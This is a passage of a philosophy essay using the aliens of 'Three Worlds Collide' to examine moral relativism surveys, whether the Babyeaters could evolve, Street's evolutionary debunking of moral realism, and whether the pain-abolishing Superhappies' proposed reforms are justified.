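| Experiment | Same culture | Mamilon | Pentar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkissian and colleagues, New York, 223 people | 5.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Sarkissian and colleagues, Charleston, 61 people | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Khoo and Knobe, online, 248 people | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
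| Khoo and Knobe, online, 521 people | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Sousa and colleagues, online, 615 people | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.3 |

The order is the same every time, so the effect of distance looks reliable. But the original average of 3.2 for the Pentar is the lowest of the five, and the average in the two largest experiments is slightly above the midpoint. Ordinary people are less sure that an alien must be wrong than that a neighbour must be, but these results don't show that most of them think the alien could be right.

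### Do people understand the question?

Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, argue that most participants don't interpret such questions as questions about metaethics, or at least not in the way researchers intend. If so, the answers aren't a reliable measure of what people believe about the nature of morality. A participant who answers "both could be correct" might mean that both are sincere, that both are following their upbringing, or that it isn't the participant's place to judge. One of Sousa's participants explained a relativist answer by saying that both individuals "believe their statements to be true", which is the case whenever two people sincerely disagree.

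Better answer options can solve part of the problem. *Implicit Metaethical Intuitions* (2021) let people say that neither person was correct or incorrect, an answer an expressivist could choose. It counted people as objectivists on a question only if they said exactly one person was correct, both when the two people shared a culture and when they didn't. But more options don't help someone who misunderstands what "correct" is supposed to mean. Moss has argued separately that surveys can't detect some plausible metaethical positions, and that qualitative methods have several advantages. An interviewer could at least ask a participant in what sense the Pentar might be right.

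### Asking about Moral Twin Earth directly

The philosopher John Park presented a simplified version of Moral Twin Earth to 116 people in the United States, 102 in Singapore and 53 people with philosophy doctorates. He asked them whether an Earthling and a Twin Earthling were talking about the same thing when they used their moral terms. He described the results in *Moral Twin Earth* (2018), a post on the blog Dance of Reason, while he was still trying to replicate them.

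| Group | Same thing | Different things | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 70% | 2% |
| Singapore | 38% | 62% | 0% |
| Philosophers | 40% | 41% | 19% |

Horgan and Timmons would have expected "same thing" to be by far the most common answer. A commenter on the post objected that people might think the two planets disagree without concluding that their words share a meaning. Khoo and Knobe's results give this objection empirical support. Someone could, without contradiction, tell Park that the speakers are talking about different things and tell Khoo and Knobe that they disagree.

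The comparison with water may also be less secure than it looks. In *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, Wisdom (2021) tested whether English speakers treat words for natural kinds such as "water" as naming the same underlying stuff in every possible situation, and reports that their intuitions aren't uniform enough to support Horgan and Timmons's argument.

### From what people say to what words mean

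Khoo and Knobe point out that people's answers can be evidence about language even if the answers are false. Suppose one person says, "The speed of light here is 186,000 miles per second", and someone elsewhere says, "The speed of light here is not 186,000 miles per second". Whether we think one of them must be wrong depends on our physics as well as on what "here" means. A linguist can still learn something about the word from the pattern of our answers, if we understand the word. Similarly, a participant might be mistaken about whether a Pentar can be right and still use the word "wrong" competently.

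This defence works better for Khoo and Knobe's questions than for Park's. Khoo and Knobe asked whether two speakers disagreed, which people judge in conversation every day. Park asked whether words on two planets refer to the same thing, and Dowell denies that knowing the word "good" enables anyone to answer that. Park replies that people's judgements about reference tend to match how they use words. He concludes that different theories of reference may be true of different people, even within one culture. If so, the reference of "good" might be determined differently for two Americans who had argued about morality all their lives, and a split vote on one story seems weak evidence for that.

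Even if everyone surveyed gave the same answer, much of the dispute about the Babyeaters would remain open. Sousa and colleagues note that people might say only one side is correct because denying it strikes them as absurd, like denying that 2 + 2 = 4, and not because they believe in moral facts out in the world. A moral realist and Yudkowsky could therefore choose the same answer about a Babyeater who had learned English but disagree about what makes it true, and the survey wouldn't show which of them was right.

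## Do the stories show that human values are an accident?

Surveys can tell us what people would say about a Pentar or a Babyeater, but not whether such a creature could exist. Many readers still finish the stories feeling that human values are an accident, and that with a different history we would be eating our children or sorting pebbles. That feeling runs together four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

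- **Such aliens are conceivable.** Someone can describe them without contradiction. A story is good evidence for this if it still makes sense once the author fills in the details.
- **They could evolve.** This needs a series of steps from an ordinary animal to the alien, each of which natural selection would favour or at least allow.
- **They are likely.** This needs a comparison between that route and all the others evolution might take, and we have only one planet to learn from.
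- **Human values are therefore arbitrary.** Biology can't show this on its own. It also needs a premise about what would make a value more than arbitrary.

A shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order, but nobody should expect it to. Someone could also believe that the galaxy is full of Babyeaters and still think they are all wrong.

### Could the Babyeaters have evolved?

Yudkowsky's history of the Babyeaters depends on group selection, in which a trait spreads because it helps the group, even though it harms the individuals who have it. Biologists are usually wary of such explanations because cheats tend to outbreed the individuals who make the sacrifice. If some parents have fewer young to save the tribe's food, the parents who don't limit themselves will leave more descendants, and restraint will die out.

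The Babyeaters' punishments solve this problem. Sparing a child no longer gives an advantage, and neither does leaving the punishing to others, because they also punish anyone who fails to punish. War then favours the tribes that raise the most adults. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Yudkowsky adds that Babyeaters don't have two sexes. Human conquerors have often killed the men and kept the women, but a defeated Babyeater tribe's genes disappear with it.

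A reader called Carl thought this history very improbable. LessWrong lists his comments under the account of Carl Shulman, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He asked why parents didn't keep their young in separate pens and feed them from their own share. Many animals feed only their own offspring. Babyeaters can evidently recognise theirs, since some try to spare their own children during the cull. Separate pens would also be much simpler to evolve than a system for making a whole tribe cull its young even-handedly.

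Yudkowsky replied that evolution fails to do many things that look like good ideas. Shulman then pointed out that the common pen gives parents a second way to cheat. The tribe punishes them for sparing their children, but not for neglecting the crystal farm. The food a parent grows feeds everybody's young, while every extra child it bears is its own. Parents who farm less and breed more will therefore do better than their neighbours, until the tribe has a vast number of children and almost nothing to feed them.

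In his example, a tribe puts 90% of its effort into reproduction and 10% into food. It bears 5,000 young, has enough food for 30, and eats the other 4,970. He then supposes that a new gene variant, X, makes its carriers insist that adults spend most of their effort on food. The carriers punish anyone who doesn't, and anyone who fails to punish.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much the tribe could gain. Call its total effort 100 units, and assume that costs rise in proportion. Bearing a child costs 90 ÷ 5,000 = 0.018 units, and feeding one to adulthood costs 10 ÷ 30, or about 0.333. If the tribe doubled its farming to 20 units, it would still bear over 4,400 young and could raise 60 of them. If it bore only as many as it could feed, each would cost about 0.351 units in total. The tribe could then raise about 285, more than nine times as many as before, and eat none. (These figures flatter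 the reform a little, because the adults recover some energy by eating their young, and because good farmland might run out.)

The average parent in the reformed tribe would have more surviving children, and the tribe would win its wars. Shulman concluded that group selection would favour X, probably more strongly than baby-eating. The objection is powerful because it uses Yudkowsky's own mechanism. If punishment and war can make a tribe eat its children, they should also make it grow more food and give birth to fewer children.

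Yudkowsky's best reply was that producing infants might take very few resources. He assumed that children use most of their resources during a later period of rapid growth, and that the Babyeaters cull their young just before it. If births took 10% of the tribe's effort and food took 90%, moving all the effort from births to farming would let the tribe raise at most about 11% more children. The cull might make up for that loss by removing children with weak immune systems or low intelligence.

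Shulman doubted that the young could take so few resources to produce, since the aliens' own recordings show them large enough to see and chase. He also asked why, if a full-sized Babyeater brain fits into such a tiny body, the adults hadn't become dwarfs, since five hundred dwarfs with tools would easily defeat one giant.

Yudkowsky also argued that the first Babyeater with X would regard all its neighbours as wicked and be thrown out of the tribe. Shulman answered that one or two determined punishers can recruit others by threatening them. The norm of eating children must also have started among a few individuals, so the same objection would apply to it.

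By the end, Yudkowsky accepted that he was assuming a complicated adaptation had evolved without a comparatively simple improvement following it. He said this does happen in nature and he wasn't ashamed to use it in fiction. He had needed baby-eating aliens for the story, so he "wrote the bottom line first" and then filled in an explanation. Shulman agreed that the story contained no contradiction, but called it "a probabilistic surprise".

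Both men thought that Babyeaters could evolve, but Shulman made the better case that they probably wouldn't. Yudkowsky mentions that group selection has produced cannibalism in experiments, which supports his side. In the best-known case, the biologist Michael Wade bred from groups of flour beetles whose numbers stayed low. Their descendants ate more of one another's eggs and young instead of laying fewer eggs. But Wade chose which groups would breed, and nobody does that in nature.

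### Bees, lions and a better example

Shulman cared about these details because he thought the story was meant to convince optimistic science fiction fans that evolution could produce a horrible alien morality. For that purpose, the Babyeaters should be reasonably probable, and he would have preferred a "near-miss" based on something common among animals on Earth. Their evolution wouldn't matter if they only had to represent such a morality to readers who already accepted that one was possible.

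Shulman didn't think real aliens were likely to be kinder than those in the story. He suspected that a large share of evolved civilisations, perhaps the great majority, had moralities at least as abhorrent as the Babyeaters', though he said it was very hard to be confident. Yudkowsky twice asked him for an alien that was both more probable and more evil, but Shulman didn't name one in the thread.

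Charles Darwin had suggested a good candidate in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became as developed as ours, though not necessarily the same conscience as ours. He thought that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

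Darwin imagined bees with intelligence, and they are easier to believe in than the Babyeaters because real bees already kill one another. Workers drive out or kill the males when the hive no longer needs them, and queens kill rival queens. Their cooperation also doesn't require group selection among strangers. Full sisters share three-quarters of their genes because of the way bees, ants and wasps inherit them, whereas a mother and daughter share half. As Shulman says of ants, a female can therefore do very well by helping her mother produce more sisters.

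That addition is the uncertain part. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely aspire to a milder solution to overpopulation. Darwin wasn't so sure, since many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls. The Babyeaters, who keep the winnowing although they could limit births, read almost like an answer to Sidgwick. But Yudkowsky decided on that outcome before he wrote the history, so it isn't evidence against Sidgwick's claim.

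The American philosopher Sharon Street gives more examples in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). A male lion will often kill cubs that aren't his, and their mother soon accepts him as a mate. If humans had evolved like lions, Street suggests, men would often feel that the situation demanded killing another man's children, and women wouldn't hold it against them. Or we might have evolved like bonobos, and felt that all kinds of situations called for sex with all kinds of partners. If we had evolved like social insects, we might care about our own survival only so far as it was useful to the community.

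Street claims that if our basic impulses had been very different, the moral judgements we reached by reflecting on them would have been different too, in roughly corresponding ways. She doesn't claim that an intelligent lion would have to approve of whatever its instincts suggested, since people can notice an impulse, step back from it and reject it. Her claim seems very plausible and supports value contingency better than the Babyeaters do, but it leaves open how far a clever species could reason its way out of its instincts.

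### What if evolution chose our values?

Street uses this contingency to attack realism, the view that there are independent truths about morality, about what is good and about what anyone has reason to do. She starts from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on our values. People everywhere tend to think they have reason to stay alive, help their children and repay kindness. Hardly anyone thinks that helping their own children is something to avoid, since parents who thought so would have left few descendants.

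In Street's account, our ancestors inherited a primitive tendency to feel that something was called for, as a bird might feel a pull to feed its chicks, rather than complete judgements such as "one ought to help those who help you". These tendencies shaped the judgements people made once they had language. She describes the evolutionary claims as speculation, and says only what would follow if they were roughly right.

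She writes that a creature that saw kinship as a reason to do harm would attack its own offspring and quickly die out. The Babyeaters cast doubt on this example. They attack ninety-nine out of every hundred of their children and still leave descendants, because the surviving child is better fed. But this supports her argument overall. If selection can favour even this behaviour in some circumstances, the range of values it might favour is wider than her example suggests.

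Realists have to explain how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value. They might say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get you there only by astonishing luck. She concludes that if there were no relation, most of our values would probably be wrong.

Realists might instead say that selection favoured our ancestors because they could see the truth about value. Derek Parfit suggested that we might have been selected for our ability to respond to reasons, much as cheetahs were selected for speed. Street thinks there is a better explanation. The judgement that you should help those who have helped you works rather like the reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface. It links a situation to a useful response, whether or not the judgement is true. Her explanation is simpler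 because it doesn't need independent truths, and it makes clearer why we ended up with these judgements and not others.

The Babyeaters make Parfit's suggestion seem less plausible. Natural selection gave humans a horror of eating children because that horror helped them reproduce, and in the story it gave the Babyeaters a reverence for eating children for the same reason. A realist who thinks humans can recognize the moral truth about eating children has to explain why the same process led the Babyeaters to the opposite view.

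### How realists answer

Street argues that we can't rely on reflection to correct for evolution's influence on our values. She agrees that reflection has changed them a great deal, but says we can only test a value against other values, which selection has also shaped. A Babyeater philosopher could likewise spend a lifetime making the winnowing consistent with honour and loyalty and get no closer to concluding that the children should be spared.

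Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think that at least one of our moral principles is not a product of evolution. In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), they defend Sidgwick's principle that each individual's good matters as much as anyone else's. It is easy to see why evolution would make us care about ourselves, our relatives and people who might return a favour, but hard to see why it would make us care equally about strangers on the other side of the world. They conclude that we reach this principle by reason, as we reach truths of advanced mathematics that were no use to our ancestors. On their view, evolution casts doubt on selfishness and favouritism but not on impartial benevolence.

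If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, a Babyeater that reasoned well enough could discover that its children's good counts as much as its own. But this principle doesn't determine what is good for a child. A Babyeater might accept complete impartiality and conclude that the children of every tribe deserve an equally thorough winnowing. Our belief that pain is bad is the kind of belief that selection would have produced whether or not it was true, and Street's paper also challenges the realist's account of pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer also need to rule out other causes of our belief in impartiality, such as religion or trade between peoples, because a belief can be false even if evolution doesn't explain it.

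The philosopher David Copp avoids the dilemma by linking moral truth to the conditions in which we evolved. According to *Street’s Evolutionary Debunking Argument*, he thinks moral truths apply to all humans but are grounded in our social context. On his view, roughly, a moral code is true if a society that lived by it would be best able to meet its needs. It would then be unsurprising if evolution had pushed us towards the moral truth, since groups that met their needs would have tended to survive.

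On Copp's view, the Babyeaters' winnowing might once have been right for them, because their ancestors couldn't feed all their young and the practice helped the tribe to last. It might now be wrong, because their descendants have the technology to limit births and their society no longer needs the winnowing. Many people would welcome the conclusion that it is wrong now but couldn't accept that it was ever right.

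Street later compared realists to people who buy one ticket in a huge lottery and assume that they have won. If countless systems of value are possible and only one is true, why should it be ours? In his blog post *Moral Lottery* (2011), the philosopher Richard Chappell asks why we should give every system the same odds. We know that each lottery ticket has an equal chance because we know how lotteries work, but we know of nothing similar that would give "torture is good" the same chance of being true as "torture is bad".

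Chappell is right that equal odds need an argument. But a Babyeater could use his reply to conclude that sparing children is very unlikely to be right, so much depends on the starting point. Realists can say that the Babyeater's starting point is wrong, but they would be relying on their own moral judgements, and Street doubts that these are any more reliable.

Yudkowsky thinks "right" names the standard that human judgement tracks, so he doesn't need a coincidence to explain why human judgement is fairly good at tracking what is right. By the same reasoning, Babyeaters would be fairly good at tracking what is "babyeating". On this view, neither species has to worry that it is hopelessly wrong about its own subject. The view will disappoint realists who hoped for a truth that would also count against the Babyeaters by their own standards.

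### Could a mind care only about pebbles?

All these arguments assume that a mind with very strange values could think clearly about them and still keep them. Philosophers have invented several people like this. One counts blades of grass, another wants only to clasp his hands, and a third, the ideally coherent Caligula, wants above all to make others suffer. None of them is mistaken about the facts, and each has a consistent set of values. In "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), Street calls them ideally coherent eccentrics.

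Cases like Caligula's are usually an objection to views like Street's, on which what a person has reason to do depends on what that person values. Her view seems to imply that Caligula has every reason to go on torturing people, and she accepts this. A commenter on a post by exapologist (2013) reports that she asks readers to set aside their intuitions about strictly *moral* reasons, which may differ from the reasons a person has overall. Caligula could then be thoroughly wicked and still have no reason to stop.

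Her main example is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She argues that he looks irrational only because we haven't imagined him properly. In her version he is called Indy, and a quirk of his nature makes him calmly detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking on hot coals. Scheduling a painful operation for a Tuesday then seems quite sensible.

Chappell objects in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that Street has changed the case. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. So he really wants to avoid suffering, and he happens not to suffer on Tuesdays. Chappell proposes a test in which Indy chooses between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when a machine will convince him that it is Wednesday so that he feels all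 of it. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

A Pebblesorter would pass a test like this more easily. Parfit's man cares about agony on six days of the week, so he already has a reason to care about the same agony on the seventh. A heap of 13 differs from a heap of 14 because 13 is prime, and the Pebblesorters respond to that difference consistently even though they can't name it. Someone can still object that heaps don't matter, but a Pebblesorter has no reason to accept that.

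*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Parfit's man to argue that very intelligent minds would give up such goals. It claims that if he were fully rational, he would recognise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad his pain is. The post extends this to a mind ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann. The claim about Tuesdays is reasonable, but it doesn't support the extension very well. Parfit's man already cares about pain and could apply that concern more evenly. Extra intelligence would help him see any inconsistency, but it wouldn't give a Pebblesorter a concern it had never had. The argument needs a further claim, which Street denies, that some things matter in themselves and that a sufficiently rational mind would both recognise them and care about them.

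The LessWrong post *Are (sentient) pebblesorters possible?* doubts that a conscious being could have any fixed terminal value except the act of valuing. It argues that we want knives, cups, love and money at different times, so the wanting must be what matters most to us. This argument is weak because wanting can be part of every goal without being the goal, just as chewing is part of every meal but we don't eat in order to chew. One reader commented that the post made too many tangled claims to be easy to answer. The post is more convincing when it says that people's values change, because the parable never explains why the Pebblesorters' devotion to heaps has stayed the same for thousands of years.

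Biology gives a better reason for doubt. Any animal that evolved would need hunger, fear and some interest in its mate and young long before it could reflect on its values. The Pebblesorters' ancestors must have eaten because they were hungry, whatever Pebblesorter philosophers say. A Pebblesorter who reflected would therefore have other desires to draw on, and might one day decide that making heaps was a waste of a short life.

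Yudkowsky seems to expect something similar of humans. In the comments on *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, Richard Hollerith wrote that suffering was unimportant, and that the most evil end he could imagine was to put as much matter as possible into enormous black holes, because this would permanently destroy the universe's potential. Yudkowsky told him he was now officially as weird as a Yudkowskian alien. Another reader asked whether Hollerith would change his mind if he knew more and thought faster. Yudkowsky gave a 95% chance that he would under a substantial fraction of the reasonable interpretations of that condition, and perhaps an 80% chance that he would under most of them. Hollerith complained that numbers without a calculation were useless.

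Yudkowsky can consistently expect reflection to change Hollerith but not a Pebblesorter, because he thinks Hollerith has the rest of human nature to draw on. It follows that the less a mind cares about anything else, the more likely it is to keep an eccentric goal. A machine built to care only about heaps might never change its goal, but the Pebblesorters are supposed to have evolved, and a species that evolved with a full set of animal desires might change.

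### From accident to arbitrary

If the galaxy were full of clever species that eat their young and would never regret it, human values would be contingent and perhaps rare. It wouldn't follow that they are arbitrary, because something could still favour them over the alternatives.

Many things depend on accidents without being arbitrary. A woman may love her husband because they both missed the same train, but she can still give good reasons for loving him. Because we were born after Copernicus, most of us believe that the Earth goes round the Sun. If we had been born earlier, we would have believed the opposite, but the evidence would still have been there to find.

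A sceptic will reply that astronomers can check their beliefs against the sky, whereas people can only check their values against other values. This is Street's point about contaminated tools, and it shows that the argument depends on the premise that a value is arbitrary unless something outside all our values supports it. Given this premise, the contingency of our values is worrying because it suggests that they have no such support. Otherwise, the argument shows only that our values have biological origins.

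Realists tend to accept something like the premise and say that independent moral truths provide the support. Street rejects the premise. She holds that something can be valuable only from the standpoint of a creature that already values things, so no one's values could have outside support. Yudkowsky also rejects it, and would deny that his reasons for saving a child are incomplete merely because they don't move a Babyeater.

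A reader in the 2009 thread noticed that the demand might undermine itself, since "Non-arbitrariness seems like a pretty arbitrary thing to care about." Hollerith answered that he just preferred values that could be stated as simply as possible, and that this was no more unstable than the scientific preference for simple theories. But simplicity is a poor guide to what matters, since "Build prime heaps" is much simpler than anything most humans would accept as a full account of a good life.

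Independent truths might not provide the right kind of support anyway. Timothy Williamson argues in *Good as Usual* (2025) that realism about value is easy to defend once we accept his general view of facts and knowledge. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees that it is easy to defend, or as easy as realism about other high-level properties, but says that realists also wanted what Allan Gibbard calls "conclusive to-be-doneness", a property that would settle what to do. Facts about correct heaps have no such property, since a human visitor can accept that a heap of 91 is incorrect and still leave it alone.

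A moral judgement may also be something between a truth that binds every possible mind and a mere preference. Building on Street's work, Hopster (2017) proposes in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* that when we call a moral judgement objective, we mean that it holds from different evaluative standpoints, not that it is independent of them all. He thinks ordinary people treat objectivity as a matter of degree. In one study he cites, participants mostly classed both early abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues, but they treated the first as objective in only 15% of cases and the second in 60% to 85%. If "don't eat children" held from every human standpoint and failed only from the Babyeaters', it would not be completely invariant, but it would be much more objective than a mere preference.

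The history of a value can still give someone a reason to abandon it. A man who favours his own ethnic group may learn that this feeling helped his ancestors win fights over land. If he also cares about fairness, he may decide to trust the feeling less. The Babyeaters know that the winnowing began when crystal was scarce, and they now have other ways to limit their numbers. They could treat this as a reason to stop, but they have no other value that would make this history count against the winnowing.

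## Are the pain-abolishing aliens wrong, and is their compromise fair?

Pain has a history rather like the winnowing's. It helped our ancestors survive, and the humans in *Three Worlds Collide* have kept it even though they could probably now do without much of it. The Superhappies can't tell whether humans want to keep it or have just never thought it through.

### The case against pain

The Superhappies can make their case without claiming that only pleasure matters. A child in pain wants it to stop and never agreed to it. The humans think this is reason enough to rescue Babyeater children, so they need to explain why it isn't reason enough to end their own children's pain.

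Akon finds this hard to answer. Alone with the Confessor, he wonders why doctors only partly numb a ten-year-old's broken finger while the child screams. The Confessor reminds him that the Superhappies "are not asking the same question we are", so their opinion is no evidence about what is right. This fixed-computation view works well against a Babyeater who praises the winnowing, but less well against the Superhappies, because they start from things humans already believe, such as that a child's pain is bad. Humans can't dismiss an argument from that premise just because an alien thought of it.

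The Confessor then asks whether Akon would like a life without pain or sorrow, having sex all day. Akon says not really, and the Confessor thinks that settles the question. But Akon had asked about a child, and he answered as an adult speaking for himself.

A commenter on *The Super Happy People* asked of the Superhappies, "Aren't they right?" If children needed pain in order to explore and learn, the commenter argued, humans should be able to convince the Superhappies, who also value learning. Another commenter, Aleksei, wanted the aliens to invite every human infant to leave its parents. He expected them all to accept, and said that parents who disliked this should find a way to have children who would rather stay. Others objected that children rarely want to leave their parents, and that a baby a few months old can't consent to anything. But that also means it can't consent to keeping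 its capacity for pain, so someone has to decide for it, even if they decide to leave it as it is.

### A human version of the programme

The British philosopher David Pearce has proposed something similar for real people. In "The Hedonistic Imperative", a manifesto he put online in 1995, he argues that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in all sentient life. He predicts that the world's last unpleasant experience will be an event with a precise date.

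Pearce proposes "gradients of bliss". Moods would still rise and fall with events, but the whole scale would move up until even a bad day felt better than a good day does now. He wants to keep the variation because people who felt the same bliss all the time would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Someone who touched a hot stove would feel a little less wonderful and pull their hand away.

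Some people already live with little of the pain that the Superhappies want to abolish. In 2019, researchers described Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland who has felt almost no pain or anxiety because of a rare genetic variation. She has sometimes noticed that she was burning herself only when she smelled the burning. Nobody who read about her seems to have concluded that her life was less than human.

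Pearce hopes to persuade people, mainly parents choosing genes for their children, whereas the Superhappies are prepared to use force. He is also more consistent about animals. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* asked why cats, chimps and dolphins should suffer, and concluded that the aliens ought to redesign the whole ecology. Pearce accepts that conclusion, even for predators. The Superhappies never mention animals, although they promise to answer any child, anywhere, who calls for pain to stop.

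### What is pain for?

The obvious human reply is that pain protects us. People born unable to feel it bite their tongues and walk on broken bones, and many die young. Leprosy leads to similar injuries because it destroys nerves. As a substitute for pain, the surgeon Paul Brand gave leprosy patients gloves with pressure sensors that set off a warning signal, but the patients tended to ignore it. When he tried electric shocks, they switched the system off before doing anything that would trigger it. Pain seems to work partly because we can't ignore it or turn it off.

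This is a good reason not to remove pain without replacing it. But Pearce and the Superhappies would replace it with something else that moved people to protect themselves, and the Superhappies have built starships without pain. They might still get the replacement wrong for humans. They have known about human bodies for about a day, and in their first transmission they assumed that women enjoy childbirth, so they showed tentacles pushing the baby back in to make the pleasure last. One commenter thought the Lady 3rd's bafflement at human reluctance was a reason not to let her species alter anybody.

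A second reply is that some pains are part of things we value. Someone who felt nothing when a friend died would hardly have been a friend. This reply works for grief but not for toothache, so the three things the Superhappies want humans to give up need separate answers. Bodily pain is the easiest to give up, if something else can serve its purpose. Embarrassment is harder, because people learn from it what others expect of them, though many shy people would gladly have less. Romantic trouble is the hardest. It often arises because one person loves another who loves someone else. To abolish it, the Superhappies would have to change love itself, by altering whom people love or how much they mind when they aren't loved back.

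People who defend the present amount of pain also face the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord proposed in 2006. Anyone who thinks that neither less pain nor more would be better has to explain why we happen to have the right amount. Natural selection adjusted pain to help our ancestors reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the resulting amount also gave life the most meaning. Yudkowsky said in the comments on the True Ending that the Superhappies seem to lack "status quo bias", our tendency to prefer whatever we already have.

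### Who gets to choose?

The Lady 3rd's account of the kiritsugu shows how little choice matters to her species. In the early days, she says, some Superhappies gave up happiness to become perfectly skilled at helping others, and the rest forcibly returned them to normal. Those who gave up happiness presumably knew what they were losing, and their reason was generous. If the Superhappies wouldn't tolerate that choice in their own people, they are unlikely to respect a human adult's decision to keep pain.

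The Superhappies' best argument is about children, who can't choose, so it doesn't support overriding adults' choices. A reader of the fifth part suggested a compromise that fits this difference, in which humans would have pain switched off by default but could turn it on if they wanted it. The Superhappies could learn to live with humans who did. They might object to sharing those humans' pain, but the Lady 3rd says they could stop sharing the pain of a species they couldn't repair.

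In the Normal Ending, a quarter of the ship's crew kill themselves after learning the terms. On Earth, many parents kill themselves and their children, and the government hides this from the Superhappies, who would try to stop it. Akon can't understand the suicides, because he thinks being reduced to nothing is surely a bigger change than the one the aliens propose. He may well be right. Even so, the reform causes terrible suffering before it ends any, and the Superhappies don't know this because they never understood what they were asking for.

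Dmitriy, another reader of the fifth part, compared the change to a lobotomy. He said that if a procedure made him a completely different person, he would consider it murder even if it did him no other damage. Someone asked whether he would also consider it a birth. That is a fair question, because the procedure would produce a person who is glad to exist. But being glad afterwards wouldn't justify the procedure, just as it wouldn't justify the bargain in the Normal Ending.

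### Would we lose everything that matters?

Yudkowsky posted the essay "Value is Fragile" on 29 January 2009, the day before the novella began to appear. He argued that human value has many parts, and that losing just one of certain parts could make the future worthless. For instance, a mind without our kind of boredom might repeat one experience forever, feeling each time that it was wonderfully new. Or a civilisation might make real discoveries with no conscious being there to enjoy them.

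Neither example describes the Superhappies. In another essay that month, Yudkowsky named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three human qualities he would put at the top of a list. If aliens had evolved just these, he wrote, we might want to be friends with them. The Superhappies have sympathy and are apparently conscious, and they cross space to look at a nova, which suggests some appetite for new things. The Confessor says that their civilisation isn't hateful to humans. Akon expects the altered humans to be only a little less than human, since they will still have art, stories and love.

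The essay gives a better argument against letting the Superhappies edit human values than against the life they lead, because an editor who misunderstands one part of those values may ruin the rest. But Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns that an outcome isn't necessarily unlikely just because few arrangements produce it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. The Superhappies are trying to preserve human love and art, so they may succeed, but so far they understand both poorly.

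Philosophers usually argue against a life of mere pleasure with Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine gives you any experiences you like. You might believe that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expects you to refuse to plug in, because you want to do these things, not just feel as if you were doing them. He thinks you also want to be a certain kind of person, and that someone floating in a tank isn't any particular kind of person.

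All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a page on a wiki about storytelling, explains why this sort of objection may not apply to the Superhappies. It says people refuse "wireheading", or direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, because they want to keep their friends, create things and make discoveries. The Superhappies do all three. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, but the wiki says the choice here is between Socrates dissatisfied and "Archimedes satisfied".

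The page also mentions rats that pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains until they died, with a note that it has no source for them. James Olds and Peter Milner did report in 1954 that rats would press a lever for such stimulation. But as the page adds, wanting and liking depend on different brain circuits, so a rat that can't stop pressing may not be enjoying itself.

Nozick described a second device that is closer to the Superhappies' offer, a "transformation machine" that would turn us into whatever sort of person we would like to be. The Superhappies offer something similar, but they have chosen most of the changes themselves. The resulting life would not be an illusion, but humans can still object that they don't want to become those people. Some of that reluctance may be mere attachment to the life they know. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to imagine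 that they had been in an experience machine all along, roughly half said they would rather stay than return to an unfamiliar real life.

### Can humans refuse one reform and impose another?

If humans may resist the Superhappies but reform the Babyeaters, there must be a difference between the cases that doesn't depend on who is human. Children protest in both cases, so protest alone doesn't distinguish them, but the children ask for different things. A Babyeater child is asking not to die. A human child with a broken finger is asking for the finger to stop hurting, not for the aliens to make heartbreak impossible, so a good anaesthetic would be enough.

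Protest can't be the whole answer, though. One commenter on *The Super Happy People* proposed altering Babyeater children so that they wanted to be eaten, or at least didn't suffer. Nobody would then protest, but the children would still die.

Human adults often approve, looking back, of some pain they had as children. A LessWrong user posting in the character of a paperclip-maximising machine asked whether this would also excuse the winnowing if we could be certain that the child would grow up to endorse it. Another user replied that an adult who endorses the winnowing knows it won't be one of those eaten. In a family of a hundred with one survivor, we never hear from the other ninety-nine, whereas almost every child who breaks a finger grows up and can say whether the pain was worth it. The same distinction would condemn any human custom that killed most of the children subjected to it,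 so it isn't special pleading. However, it doesn't justify the suffering of a human child who dies in pain.

The harms also differ enormously in severity. The ship's Engineer works out that a Babyeater child's brain survives in its parent's stomach, in pain and cut off from its senses, and takes about a month to break down completely. According to the Pilot, the Babyeaters kill ten times as many children every year as there are adults. Humans could say that outsiders may use force only to prevent something as bad as death or torture. If they apply this rule to everyone, they can stop the winnowing and still refuse to give up embarrassment. But some human children have burns or cancers that hurt as much as torture, so humans would have to treat that pain fully or let the Superhappies do it.

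The Superhappies could ask why the line should fall there and not lower. Humans have no neutral answer, but they can ask where they would want a stronger species to draw the line when dealing with them. A commenter on *The Super Happy People* opposed war with the Babyeaters partly for this reason. He also pointed out that we rarely go to war over female circumcision in other countries. Someone who accepts a duty to invade Babyeater space should probably explain why the same duty doesn't apply to those countries.

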